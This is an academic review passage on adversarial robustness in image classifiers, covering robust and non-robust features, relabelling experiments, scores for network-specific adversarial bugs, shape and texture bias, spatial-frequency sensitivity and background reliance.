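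Adversarial training leads the network to give the weak features no weight. Each unit of weight on a weak feature would add 0.03 on average to the evidence for the correct class, but it would let an attacker subtract 0.06.

Tsipras and colleagues found the same pattern in linear classifiers that distinguish handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that were barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. Ordinary training on the strongly correlated pixels alone then produced a classifier that was more robust than the adversarially trained one. In this simple case, removing fragile features from the data was enough to produce robustness.

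Ilyas and colleagues analyse a related model in which adversarial training reduces the weight of fragile features without removing them. Each class is a normal distribution, and the two classes have opposite means and the same variances. The best ordinary classifier weights each direction by its mean divided by its variance. Robust training under an ℓ2 budget learns the same means, but it replaces each variance s with a larger one:

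$$s_r=\frac{s}{2}+\frac{1}{\lambda}+\sqrt{\frac{s}{\lambda}+\frac{s^2}{4}}$$

Here λ falls as the budget grows. Suppose one direction has a mean of 1 and a variance of 4, and another has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01. The second direction predicts the class better, because its mean is one standard deviation from zero and the first's is only half of one, but a change of 0.2 reverses it. Ordinary training gives the two directions weights of 0.25 and 10. With 1/λ = 0.1, the variances become about 4.2 and 0.14 and the weights about 0.24 and 0.73, so the ratio of the second weight to the first falls from 40 to about 3. As 1/λ grows further, this ratio approaches the ratio of the means, so in this simple case robust training makes the classifier's gradient point from one class average towards the other.

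### Images rebuilt from a network's features

Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network to filter the training images, because nobody can pick out a deep network's robust features by hand. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. For each training image, say a truck, they took another training image at random, say a frog, and changed it over 1,000 gradient steps until its representation in the robust network nearly matched the truck's. They labeled the resulting image "truck". Since they chose the starting image without regard to its label, whatever remains of the frog doesn't help to predict "truck" on average.

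These images form the "robust" dataset. Ilyas and colleagues made a "non-robust" dataset in the same way, but with a standard network. Many of its images still look like their starting images, so a person would say their labels are wrong. The researchers then used ordinary training to train new networks on each dataset and tested them on the original test set. The table gives the percentage of test images that the networks classified correctly.

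| Training images and method | Unaltered | ℓ2 budget 0.25 | ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |
| Robust dataset, ordinary training | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Non-robust dataset, ordinary training | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

A new network trained in the ordinary way on the robust dataset was substantially robust, although its training included no attacked images. Attacks with up to 2,500 steps lowered its accuracy by at most 2 points. Ilyas and colleagues got the same results when the new network had a different architecture from the one that produced the images, so the images do not simply encode the first network's weights. These results are good evidence that fragility depends on the patterns in the training data as well as on the training method.

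This result is weaker evidence that the rebuilt images contain only robust features. The new network is far less robust than the network that produced its training images, with 48.2% accuracy at a budget of 0.25 compared with 82.5%. To explain part of the gap, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on a version of the dataset built from random noise instead of from photographs. At the same budget, its robust accuracy was 77.3% on its own training images, 62.5% on test images rebuilt in the same way, and 48.3% on the original test images. The first drop is ordinary overfitting, and the second comes from the difference between rebuilt and real images. Fragile patterns that survived the rebuilding could also account for part of the gap.

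### Images with the wrong labels

The best-known experiment of Ilyas and colleagues tested whether small adversarial perturbations contain useful patterns. For each training image, they chose a target class and ran 100 steps of PGD, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, to push a standard network's prediction towards that class. They then labelled the altered image with the target class, so a picture of a dog pushed towards "cat" was labelled a cat, although it still looked like a dog. A new network trained from random weights on these images learned to classify the original test photographs by their true labels.

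In one version, Ilyas and colleagues chose the target at random, so the visible content of an image gave no information about its label. In the other, the target was always the next class in the list, so every airplane was labeled an automobile and every automobile a bird. The second version is the harder test because the visible content predicts the new label perfectly. A network that relied on that content would label real automobiles as birds and score close to zero. The table gives the clean accuracy on the original test sets. Chance is 10% on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on Restricted ImageNet. The attack on Restricted ImageNet used a budget of 3.

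| Training labels | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed images, next class as target | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The networks must have learned from the perturbations, since nothing else in the images linked them to the correct classes. In the next-class version, the CIFAR-10 network gave the true label to 43.7% of test images and the shifted label to 16.2%, so it had learned more from the invisible perturbations than from the visible objects. On CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, the random-target network reached 55% accuracy and the next-class network 44%.

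Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the next-class images built from a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the architectures that learned more from these images. This pattern is expected if adversarial examples transfer because different networks learn similar fragile features.

Perturbations built on an adversarially trained network gave a very different result. With random targets, the new network reached only 25.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With next-class targets, it gave 5.8% of test images their true label and 65.5% the shifted label, so it had learned to match the visible objects to the wrong labels. A perturbation budget of 0.5 is usually too small to change a robust network's prediction, so the perturbations rarely contained enough of the target class to teach a new network anything about that class. These results confirm that small changes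 cannot swap the features this robust network uses, but identifying those features requires larger changes.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that non-robust features alone are enough for good accuracy, which follows from their results. The results do not show that networks rely on these features as much when trained on normal photographs, where other features also predict the label. They also do not show that every adversarial example in the dataset contains a useful pattern, because the accuracy reflects the dataset as a whole.

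### Objections to the relabelling experiment

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), published in the online journal Distill, collects comments and replies on these experiments. One concern was leakage, in which an attack that pushes an image towards "cat" also moves its robust features slightly towards "cat", so that a new network could learn from that slight correlation over many images. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured the effect for random targets and found that it accounts for a small amount of test accuracy. The next-class version guards against this problem because its robust features point strongly to the wrong class, and any leakage would have to overcome them.

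Another comment, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, suggested that the perturbed images might pass on the first network's behaviour without containing any feature of the data. Ilyas and colleagues replied that the new network cannot be copying weights, because the experiment works across architectures. It can instead copy the first network's features, which they regard as their own hypothesis. If copying were enough, any set of images labelled with the first network's predictions should teach a new network to classify real photographs.

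Nakkiran tested that idea with adversarial examples designed to fool one network but not retrained copies of it. Crawford and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 with ordinary PGD and with Nakkiran's attack. Training on the PGD images gave 62.0% test accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with next-class targets. Training on images from Nakkiran's attack gave 11.3% and 7.8%, which is about chance, so a new network could learn almost nothing useful from perturbations that had fooled the first one.

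This result partly supports the claim, because it shows that the relabelling experiment can fail, which makes its success with ordinary PGD informative. It also limits the claim, since some adversarial examples contain no usable feature. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes even the initial sceptics as having replicated and largely extended the findings. That is a fair description of the experiments, but the exchange did not settle how many adversarial examples use real features, which nobody had yet measured.

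*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, by Ang Li and colleagues (2023), finds that non-robust features lose their usefulness in other training tasks. A feature that helps in only one kind of training is closer to a shortcut for that task than to a general property of the pictured objects. The relabelling results still stand on this view, but "useful" then means useful to a network learning to predict labels from that dataset.

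Usefulness also depends on the test images. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, repeated the random-target experiment on five medical classification tasks, including tissue samples and chest X-rays, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Networks trained only on the relabelled images reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) of 59.2% on tissue samples, where chance is 11%, and 81.6% on pneumonia detection, where chance is 50%. They also beat chance on the other three tasks. Mouton and colleagues did not run a next-class version, so some of this accuracy could come from leakage.

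They also compared ordinary and adversarial training on unaltered medical images and on images with blur, noise, changed contrast and similar corruptions. The table gives balanced accuracy for two of the tasks.

| Task | Ordinary training, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Ordinary training, corrupted | Adversarial training, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue samples (PathMNIST) | 88.6 | 76.1 | 24.9 | 45.8 |
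| Retinal scans (OctMNIST) | 82.9 | 72.6 | 27.7 | 60.9 |

The robust networks did better on corrupted images in four of the five tasks, with pneumonia detection as the exception. The networks trained only on non-robust features fell almost to chance on corrupted images in most tasks, so the non-robust features in these datasets are predictive only while the images keep their original quality. Mouton and colleagues used small images, one architecture and artificial corruptions, and they did not try training on corrupted images, which might have narrowed the gap.

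### Small patterns inside large ones

A useful non-robust feature could be an artefact of the dataset, such as a compression trace that is more common in pictures of one class, or a small piece of something people recognise, such as the texture of a dog's nose. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* argues that many non-robust features are of the second kind and calls them entangled with robust ones. If so, an adversarial perturbation might look like noise to a person because it changes many small pieces without changing the whole.

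To test this, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon followed Ilyas and colleagues in training networks on adversarial images relabelled so that only non-robust features were useful for predicting the new label. They then tested these networks on images rebuilt using robust networks, in which supposedly only robust features were useful. If the two sets of features had nothing in common, accuracy on the rebuilt images should be at chance or below.

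On CIFAR-10, the network trained with random targets scored between 21% and 23% on images rebuilt from robust networks, about twice chance. The network trained with shifted classes, where leakage should hurt accuracy, scored between 11% and 14%, only slightly above chance. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, the shifted-class network scored between 22% and 24%, about twice chance. The evidence for some overlap is therefore reasonable on ImageNet and thin on CIFAR-10, and most of the accuracy of ordinary networks remains unexplained on both.

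In the same experiments, a standard CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 69.2% of images rebuilt from a robust network with a training budget of 0.5. A robust network trained at that budget correctly classified only 9.9% of images rebuilt from a standard network, which is chance. So the standard network responds to much of what the robust network uses, but the robust network does not respond to the changes that give an image the standard network's features. The standard network also correctly classified 79.9% of images rebuilt from a slightly robust network, with a training budget of 1/16, compared with 58.3% of images rebuilt from another standard network. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon take this as evidence that different networks share robust features more often than non-robust ones.

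### Separating shared features from quirks of one network

The relabelling experiments test whole datasets, but Crawford and colleagues wanted a score for each adversarial example. They rely on the observation that networks trained in the same way from different random starting weights end up with similar decision boundaries. If an attack changes a pattern in the data that networks learn, the other networks should respond to it too. If only the attacked network responds, the attack has exploited a quirk of that network's weights, and Crawford and colleagues call the example an adversarial bug.

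For each network they attacked, they trained four more with the same settings and averaged their output probabilities. They then measured how much this average changed between the original and the attacked image, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. The score divides this change by a typical one:

$$JS_\Delta=\frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x_{src})\,\|\,\tilde f(x_{adv})\big)}{\rho_{y_{src},\,y_{adv}}}$$

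Here f̃ is the average output of the four networks, x_src is the original image and x_adv is the attacked one. The denominator ρ is the average distance between the outputs for two ordinary images, one from the original class and one from the target class. Suppose an attack makes one network classify a cat as a dog. If the four other networks' outputs for real cats and dogs are 0.8 apart on average and the attack moves their output by 0.04, the score is 0.05, which means the attack barely changed their output. A score near 1 means the attack changed their output about as much as replacing the cat with a dog would.

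The division matters because more confident networks produce larger distances, and robust networks are usually less confident. Bugs and shared features lie on a continuous scale, as Crawford and colleagues acknowledge, so any cut-off for the score is a convention. A low score may also occur when an image is so close to the decision boundary that a slight shift in a shared feature changes the attacked network's prediction. A high score shows only that networks with the same architecture and training data share the weakness, which might come from the architecture rather than the photographs.

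### Whether adversarial training removes quirks

Crawford and colleagues conclude that adversarial training encourages robust features and also protects against bugs. Their own results at the usual budget of 8/255 appear to contradict the second claim. They scored the successful targeted PGD attacks on a standard and a robust ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10, and 26.1% of those on the robust network scored below 0.05, compared with 0.1% on the standard network.

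These are shares of successful attacks, and the two networks differ greatly in how often attacks succeed. Multiplying each share by the drop in accuracy that the attack causes gives the share of all test images. At 8/255, the robust network's accuracy falls from 87.8% to 61.6%, a drop of 26.2 points, and 26.1% of that drop is 6.8% of all test images. The standard network's accuracy falls from 94.1% to 0.7%, and 0.1% of that drop is about 0.1% of all test images. The table repeats the calculation for the other budgets, with a dash for each score that Crawford and colleagues did not publish. The conversion is approximate because they count every attack that changes the prediction, possibly including some on images that the network had already misclassified.

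| ℓ∞ budget | Standard: drop in accuracy (points) | Standard: successful attacks scoring below 0.05 (%) | Standard: share of all images (%) | Robust: drop in accuracy (points) | Robust: successful attacks scoring below 0.05 (%) | Robust: share of all images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 27.6 | 51.4 | 14.2 | – | – | – |
| 3/255 | 90.4 | 32.3 | 29.2 | 4.6 | – | at most 4.6 |
| 5/255 | 93.4 | 10.4 | 9.7 | 9.0 | 29.8 | 2.7 |
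| 8/255 | 93.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 26.2 | 26.1 | 6.8 |
| 16/255 | – | – | – | 73.6 | 18.1 | 13.3 |
| 32/255 | – | – | – | 86.4 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

With perturbations of up to 5/255, PGD finds quirks on far fewer images for the robust network than for the standard one. At 8/255 it finds them on more images for the robust network, and this holds when the cut-off is changed. With a cut-off of 0.01, it finds them on 2.4% of all images for the robust network and 0% for the standard one. With a cut-off of 0.10, the shares are 9.6% and 0.2%.

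Despite the reversal, the standard network still has quirks at 8/255. Any change that fits within 3/255 also fits within 8/255, so at least 29% of the test images must still have a quirk within the larger budget. PGD stops finding them because it searches for the largest increase in the network's output for the target class, and once the budget is large enough, changing shared features raises that output more. Nakkiran's attack, which is designed to find quirks, still produced the chosen class on 98.1% of images when Crawford and colleagues ran it at 16/255. The score therefore describes only the examples that one attack produces, and the quirks found this way are a lower limit on those that exist.

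It is fairer to compare the two networks at budgets where the attack succeeds about equally often. PGD lowers accuracy by 27.6 points on the standard network at 1/255 and by 26.2 points on the robust one at 8/255. At these budgets, 51.4% of the successful attacks on the standard network score below 0.05, compared with 26.1% on the robust network. At budgets where the attack succeeds on most images, the shares are 32.3% for the standard network at 3/255 and 18.1% for the robust network at 16/255. Compared this way, adversarial training roughly halves the share of quirks.

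Crawford and colleagues' claim therefore holds for small changes and in relative terms, but the protection is incomplete at the budget used in training. The networks for SVHN, the house-number dataset, show a similar reversal on a smaller scale. Crawford and colleagues did not publish clean accuracies for these networks, so the shares given here are upper limits that count every misclassified image as a successful attack. At 5/255, quirks account for at most 11.2% of images on the standard network and 0.9% on the robust one. At 8/255, the limits are 0.6% and 1.4%. Results also differ by dataset. At 8/255, 3.9% of successful attacks on the robust SVHN network score below 0.05, compared with 26.1% for CIFAR-10.

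About one in four successful attacks on a robust CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 changes almost nothing that similar robust networks respond to. Researchers studying the network's features could identify most of these cases by comparing the result on a few retrained copies. At 32/255, only 2.3% of successful attacks score below 0.05, which supports using large perturbations to study features that robust networks share.

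Crawford and colleagues also measured how large a change must be to alter shared features. They took gradients from the four other networks, so that the search would follow patterns those networks had in common, and looked for the smallest change that fooled the attacked network. On CIFAR-10, this change had an average ℓ∞ size of 0.013 (about 3/255) for the standard network and 0.051 (about 13/255) for the robust one. Adversarial training thus made the change needed to alter shared features about four times as large, in addition to its effect on quirks.

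These two effects can occur separately. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) trains a network to keep its loss low under small changes to its weights instead of to the image. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the share of successful attacks scoring below 0.05 at 1/255 from 51.4% to 9.2% and raised accuracy under attack from 66.5% to 79.1%. But the smallest change that altered shared features stayed at 0.013. SAM removed many quirks and made the network somewhat harder to fool without making its features any more robust.

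### Why robust datasets give limited robustness

The score can also help explain why networks trained on robust datasets are less robust than the network that produced the images. Crawford and colleagues used their own robust network to rebuild CIFAR-10, then trained a new ResNet-50 on the rebuilt images with ordinary training. Its clean accuracy was 84.5%, close to the 87.8% of the adversarially trained network. Under attack, its accuracy was 42.2% at 3/255, 9.3% at 5/255 and 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 83.2%, 78.8% and 61.6% for the adversarially trained network.

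The new networks learned non-robust features from a dataset intended to exclude them. If the rebuilt images contained only robust features and the attacks succeeded because ordinary training left each new network with many quirks, most successful attacks should have low scores. At 8/255, the attack lowered accuracy by 82.5 points, but only 6.4% of successful attacks, or about 5% of all test images, scored below 0.05. Quirks accounted for more of the successful attacks at smaller budgets (27.8% at 3/255 and 22.6% at 5/255), but still a minority. Most of the attacks changed patterns that other networks trained on the same rebuilt images also used, and those patterns must have been fragile for the attacks to succeed.

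Crawford and colleagues checked this by rebuilding the images again, this time from the network trained on the robust dataset. The new images mostly looked like their starting images, as in the non-robust dataset, whereas images rebuilt from the adversarially trained network had looked like the class of their label. The network trained on the robust dataset had therefore not learned the adversarially trained network's features, even though its training images matched them.

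Crawford and colleagues explain this gap in robustness by arguing that a dataset does not determine which features a network learns from it. If a robust feature consists of many smaller fragile ones, as the entanglement account suggests, then an image that contains the whole also contains the pieces. For example, an image with the outline of a dog also has the texture of its nose and fur. Adversarial training penalises a network for relying on any piece that an attack can change, but ordinary training on the rebuilt images does not. Li and colleagues had instead concluded from the same gap that robust features alone might not be enough to make a network robust. The scores fit Crawford and colleagues' explanation better, at least for attacks at 8/255.

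This also weakens the evidence for entanglement from the rebuilt test sets. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon assumed that only robust features were useful in those images. If fragile patterns survive the rebuilding, a network that uses only non-robust features could score above chance by recognising those patterns directly, whether or not they are part of a larger feature.

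## Shape, texture, spatial frequency and background

A network trained on perturbed images can learn useful patterns from them, but its accuracy does not show what those patterns look like. Other tests change one visible property of ordinary photographs, such as the object's outline or the fine detail, and compare how much accuracy standard and robust networks lose.

### Shape and texture

The best-known test uses images in which shape and texture indicate different classes. Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced it in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. A standard ResNet-50 classified that image as an Indian elephant with a probability of 63.9%. A network's shape bias on such images is

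$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}}$$

where N_shape is the number of images that the network assigns to the class of the shape, and N_texture the number that it assigns to the class of the texture. All other answers drop out. A network that picks the shape 300 times and the texture 100 times has a shape bias of 0.75, and so does one that picks them 30 times and 10 times and gets every other image wrong. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, found that most of 76 networks scored between 0.1 and 0.2. They put the human figure at 0.99.

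Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, compared three standard ImageNet networks with versions adversarially trained under an ℓ2 budget of 3. The average shape bias was about 0.25 for the standard networks and 0.67 for the adversarially trained ones. But the networks chose either the shape class or the texture class on only 669 to 877 of the 1,200 images, so the score excludes between 27% and 44% of their answers.

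They also removed each property in turn. To destroy shape, they cut photographs into 4, 16 or 64 patches and shuffled them. To remove texture, they repainted photographs in random styles, converted them to pure black and white, or kept only the silhouette. They used photographs that both versions of an architecture had classified correctly, so every network started at 100%. The first row of the table gives the shape bias as a percentage, and the other rows give the percentage of altered photographs that each network still classified correctly.

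| Test | AlexNet, standard | AlexNet, robust | GoogLeNet, standard | GoogLeNet, robust | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape bias, conflicting cues | 26.4 | 65.3 | 25.1 | 65.6 | 22.2 | 70.4 |
| Shuffled patches | 34.6 | 16.9 | 49.7 | 31.2 | 58.0 | 34.5 |
| Random styles | 6.3 | 9.1 | 13.7 | 12.5 | 10.7 | 15.6 |
| Black and white | 20.1 | 35.3 | 43.5 | 44.6 | 17.0 | 53.9 |
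| Silhouettes | 7.7 | 9.3 | 10.2 | 24.1 | 4.0 | 22.3 |

Shuffling hurts the robust version more than the standard one on all three architectures. Removing texture hurts it less in eight of nine comparisons; the exception is GoogLeNet on random styles. The robust ResNet-50 still misclassifies nearly four out of five silhouettes, so it needs more than an outline to recognise most objects.

Robust networks are less accurate on unaltered images, and a less accurate network might cope worse with any distortion. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, controlled for this with an "underfit" network, trained on unaltered images but with about the same accuracy as a robust one. They tested ResNet-18s on Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 257 categories, and on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and smaller images.

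Besides stylised and shuffled images, the tests used saturated ones. Saturation pushes every pixel value towards 0 or 1 and leaves mostly contours. At level 8, a pixel value of 0.6 becomes 0.83 and 0.4 becomes 0.17. At level 1,024, they become 0.998 and 0.002. The table gives each network's accuracy on images it had classified correctly before they were altered. The shuffled images had 16 patches, and the saturated images were at level 1,024.

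| Training | Caltech, stylised | Tiny ImageNet, stylised | Caltech, shuffled | Tiny ImageNet, shuffled | Caltech, saturated | Tiny ImageNet, saturated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16.8 | 7.3 | 51.5 | 24.9 | 20.0 | 1.9 |
| Underfit | 9.8 | 7.2 | 33.4 | 23.6 | 23.1 | 2.7 |
| ℓ∞, 1/255 | 22.1 | 18.3 | 35.0 | 23.2 | 34.8 | 10.8 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 19.8 | 18.8 | 20.1 | 16.1 | 51.9 | 34.0 |
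| ℓ2, 12 | 20.1 | 19.3 | 21.0 | 17.0 | 50.8 | 35.9 |

Low clean accuracy cannot explain the gains on stylised and saturated images, because the underfit network does not show them. It may explain part of the loss on shuffled images. On Caltech-256, the underfit network shows more than half of the drop seen between the standard network and the one adversarially trained at 8/255. The gains on stylised images also vary by dataset, with adversarial training more than doubling accuracy on Tiny ImageNet but adding only three to five points on Caltech-256.

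A network can favour shape in its final answers without containing more shape detectors. Chen and colleagues labelled internal channels, the outputs of single filters, by comparing where each was active with regions that people had marked as objects, parts, textures or colours. The robust GoogLeNet had 34% more texture detectors than the standard one, 102% more colour detectors and 20% fewer object detectors. When they switched off channels one at a time, the texture detectors in the standard AlexNet mattered almost twice as much for texture-based answers as for shape-based ones, while those in the robust AlexNet mattered about equally for both. The robust AlexNet's texture detectors probably respond to simple patterns, such as edges and stripes, that later layers can combine into shapes or textures.

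### Problems with the shape-bias score

Style transfer does not separate shape from texture cleanly. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) points out that the "texture" in style-transferred images keeps colours and pieces of contour, as when a clock's texture covers the shape of an airplane. It adds that participants answered by choosing an icon, which may have encouraged them to match shapes. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows more images whose texture cue contains recognisable outlines.

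*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tested the score by removing the conflicting texture from the background while leaving the object unchanged. The score rose substantially and consistently across 86 networks, though it should hardly have changed if it measured how well a network represents the object's shape.

Shape bias can also rise without adversarial training. Katherine Hermann and colleagues report in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) that training on images with colour distortion, noise and blur reduces texture bias, and that random cropping increases it.

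The evidence on robust networks doesn't depend on this score alone, since the tests with shuffled and black-and-white images involve no style transfer. But shuffling creates artificial edges along the borders of the patches, so a network that responds strongly to contours may fail because of these edges as well as the missing shape.

### Coarse and fine detail

A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of striped patterns. Each pattern's spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles that fit across the image. A pattern with one or two cycles is coarse, like a bright sky above dark ground. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, so their finest pattern, which alternates from pixel to pixel, has 16 cycles. In natural photographs, coarse patterns are much stronger than fine ones.

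Networks can predict an image's class from either its low or its high spatial frequencies. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered photographs. Accuracy was above 30% on images reduced to blobs of colour and reached 50% on images that kept only fine detail almost invisible to people.

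They then added a single striped pattern with an ℓ2 size of 4 to each CIFAR-10 image. The standard network made many errors at every frequency except the lowest. The adversarially trained network was far more resistant to fine patterns but somewhat less resistant to the very coarsest. With random noise of size 8 restricted to a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, the standard network's error rate was less than half that of the adversarially trained network.

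PGD's perturbations differ in the same way. Against the standard network, they were spread about evenly over all frequencies, which made them much finer-grained than photographs. Against the robust network, they were mostly low-frequency, as photographs are. Yin and colleagues suggest that this may be why the gradients of robust networks look meaningful, because some methods for visualising features deliberately favour low frequencies to get recognisable pictures. They also warn that the frequencies depend on how the attack builds its perturbations.

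Removing fine detail from images does not make a standard network robust, because the network is also sensitive to medium-frequency patterns. An attack restricted to these coarser changes would still cause errors. Yin and colleagues say this is why defences based on JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, fail.

Zhang and Zhu tested classifiers on filtered Caltech-256 images. When the filter removed fine detail, a standard network classified 15.8% of the images correctly, and a network adversarially trained under ℓ∞ classified 71.1% correctly. When the filter left only fine detail, the standard network classified 16.5% correctly and the adversarially trained network 3.6%.

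One mechanism is that adversarial training can make a network's filters smoother. Chen and colleagues measured the filters' total variation, which is low when neighbouring weights are similar. Adversarial training lowered the average from 110.2 to 63.6 in AlexNet and from 36.5 to 22.8 in GoogLeNet, and AlexNet's smoother first-layer filters blocked most added noise. But in ResNet-50 the average rose slightly, from 18.4 to 20.0, so smoother filters cannot be the whole explanation.

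A preference for coarse detail makes a network more vulnerable to fog, which mainly changes coarse patterns. In Yin and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, artificial fog reduced the standard network's accuracy from 96.3% to 90.0%, a loss of 6 points, and the adversarially trained network's from 87.3% to 72.6%, a loss of almost 15. They report a similar weakness for reduced contrast, but the robust network lost 10 points in that test and the standard one lost 14, so the robust network's lower accuracy reflects its lower starting point on clean images.

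Frequency does not fully predict robustness, even to fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average strength as fog at each frequency. The network became more resistant to coarse patterns, but its accuracy in the densest fog was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for the standard network. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) applied the Fourier transform to input gradients and found that the frequencies a network is sensitive to vary with the dataset, the architecture and the training method.

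### The band of detail that people use

Subramanian and colleagues compared networks with people using critical-band masking, a method from hearing research. If noise at one level of detail stops an observer from recognising an object, the observer presumably needed that level. They showed 14 people and 76 networks greyscale, low-contrast ImageNet photographs from 16 broad classes, and added noise of varying strength to one frequency band at a time. Each of the seven bands was one octave wide, so its highest frequency was twice its lowest.

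For each frequency band, the researchers found the amount of noise that reduced accuracy to 50%. They fitted a bell curve to these thresholds and took its width at half height as the observer's bandwidth. People had a bandwidth of 1.00 octave, about the same as for recognising letters. The networks ranged from 2.30 octaves, for a vision transformer, to 5.98, for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's bandwidth spans a factor of about 63 in frequency, almost the whole range tested.

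Subramanian and colleagues conclude that adversarial training moves networks further from human vision, because bandwidth tended to grow with robustness across ResNet-50s trained with ℓ2 budgets from 0 to 5. But the network trained with a budget of 1 had the widest band, so larger budgets increased robustness without widening the band further. Accuracy on noise-free images may also affect the measured bandwidth. It fell as the budget grew, and a network that starts with lower accuracy needs less noise to fall to 50% in every band, which would make its fitted curve taller and wider.

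Across all 76 networks, a narrower spatial-frequency band went with a higher shape bias, and bandwidth explained 29% of the variance in that bias. Adversarial training breaks this pattern. It widened ResNet-50's band in these tests and raised its shape bias in tests by Chen and colleagues. A network can therefore favor shape over texture, as people do, and still depend on a much wider range of spatial frequencies than people do.

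The wide band is consistent with the finding that robust networks favour coarse detail, because a band centred on a low frequency can still extend far to either side. Subramanian and colleagues consider their results qualitatively consistent with a 2023 study by Zhe Li and colleagues, which found that robust networks rely mainly on low frequencies. But adding noise to an image and filtering it measure different things, and the two methods give different results even when people are tested.

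### Backgrounds

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, argue that adversarial training can make a network depend more on spurious features, which correlate with the class without determining it. A common example is the background. They start with a linear model that predicts a number y from inputs x with weights θ. Under an ℓp budget of ε, the largest error an attack can cause on one example is

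$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\big|\,y-\langle x+\delta,\theta\rangle\big|=\big|\,y-\langle x,\theta\rangle\big|+\varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_q,\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1$$

Robust training penalises large weights, measuring them by their ℓ2 norm for an ℓ2 attack and by the sum of their absolute values for an ℓ∞ attack.

Suppose the object and the background each supply one input, and the two inputs are always equal. A weight of 1 on the object alone predicts as well as a weight of 0.5 on each. The ℓ2 norm of the weights is 1 in the first case and about 0.71 in the second, so ℓ2 training favours using the background too. The sum of absolute weights is 1 in both cases, so ℓ∞ training favours neither. If the background input is always three times as large as the object input, a weight of one third on the background alone predicts equally well, so ℓ∞ training also favours using the background.

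In real data the two inputs do not match perfectly, so using the background loses some accuracy, and the penalty competes with that loss. In Moayeri and colleagues' simulations, models relied more on spurious inputs as the budget for ℓ2 attacks grew, but with ℓ∞ attacks they relied on those inputs only when the inputs had a larger scale.

They then tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, which were ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s trained at five budgets in each of the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. The test used ImageNet-9, a nine-class dataset that includes images of objects pasted onto new backgrounds. The gap between accuracy on same-class backgrounds and accuracy on random ones shows how much a network uses the background. Nine of the ten ℓ2 networks had a larger gap than the standard network of the same architecture, but only five of the ten ℓ∞ networks did. For the ResNet-50 trained at an ℓ2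 budget of 5, random backgrounds caused a relative drop in accuracy of 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for the standard network.

Results were similar on Waterbirds, which places land and water birds on land or water backgrounds. All ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks lost more accuracy than the standard networks when bird and background did not match. Moayeri and colleagues retrained only the last layer for this task, so the result shows which features the earlier layers made easy to use.

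Results on real photographs agree with those on the artificial pasted images. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions and settings, robust networks did worse than expected from their lower ImageNet accuracy. They did about as well as expected on ImageNet photographs with noise, blur and similar corruptions. ObjectNet also varies rotation and viewpoint, so backgrounds may not explain the whole difference.

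A spurious feature can even help against attacks. Moayeri and colleagues tinted most CIFAR-10 images in five classes slightly red and most in the other five slightly green. Networks trained on images with a stronger link between tint and class were more accurate under attack, as long as the test images had the same link. A network could therefore raise its robust accuracy on such a test set by using the tint.

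### Human-like, coarse or hard to change

In 2020, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues wrote that the internal representations of robust networks seem closer to human intuitions, but treated this as a hypothesis that still needed confirmation. Tests of individual visible properties support it for outlines. They don't support it for the range of detail the networks use or, in ℓ2-trained networks, for the use of backgrounds, so "human-like" is too broad a description.

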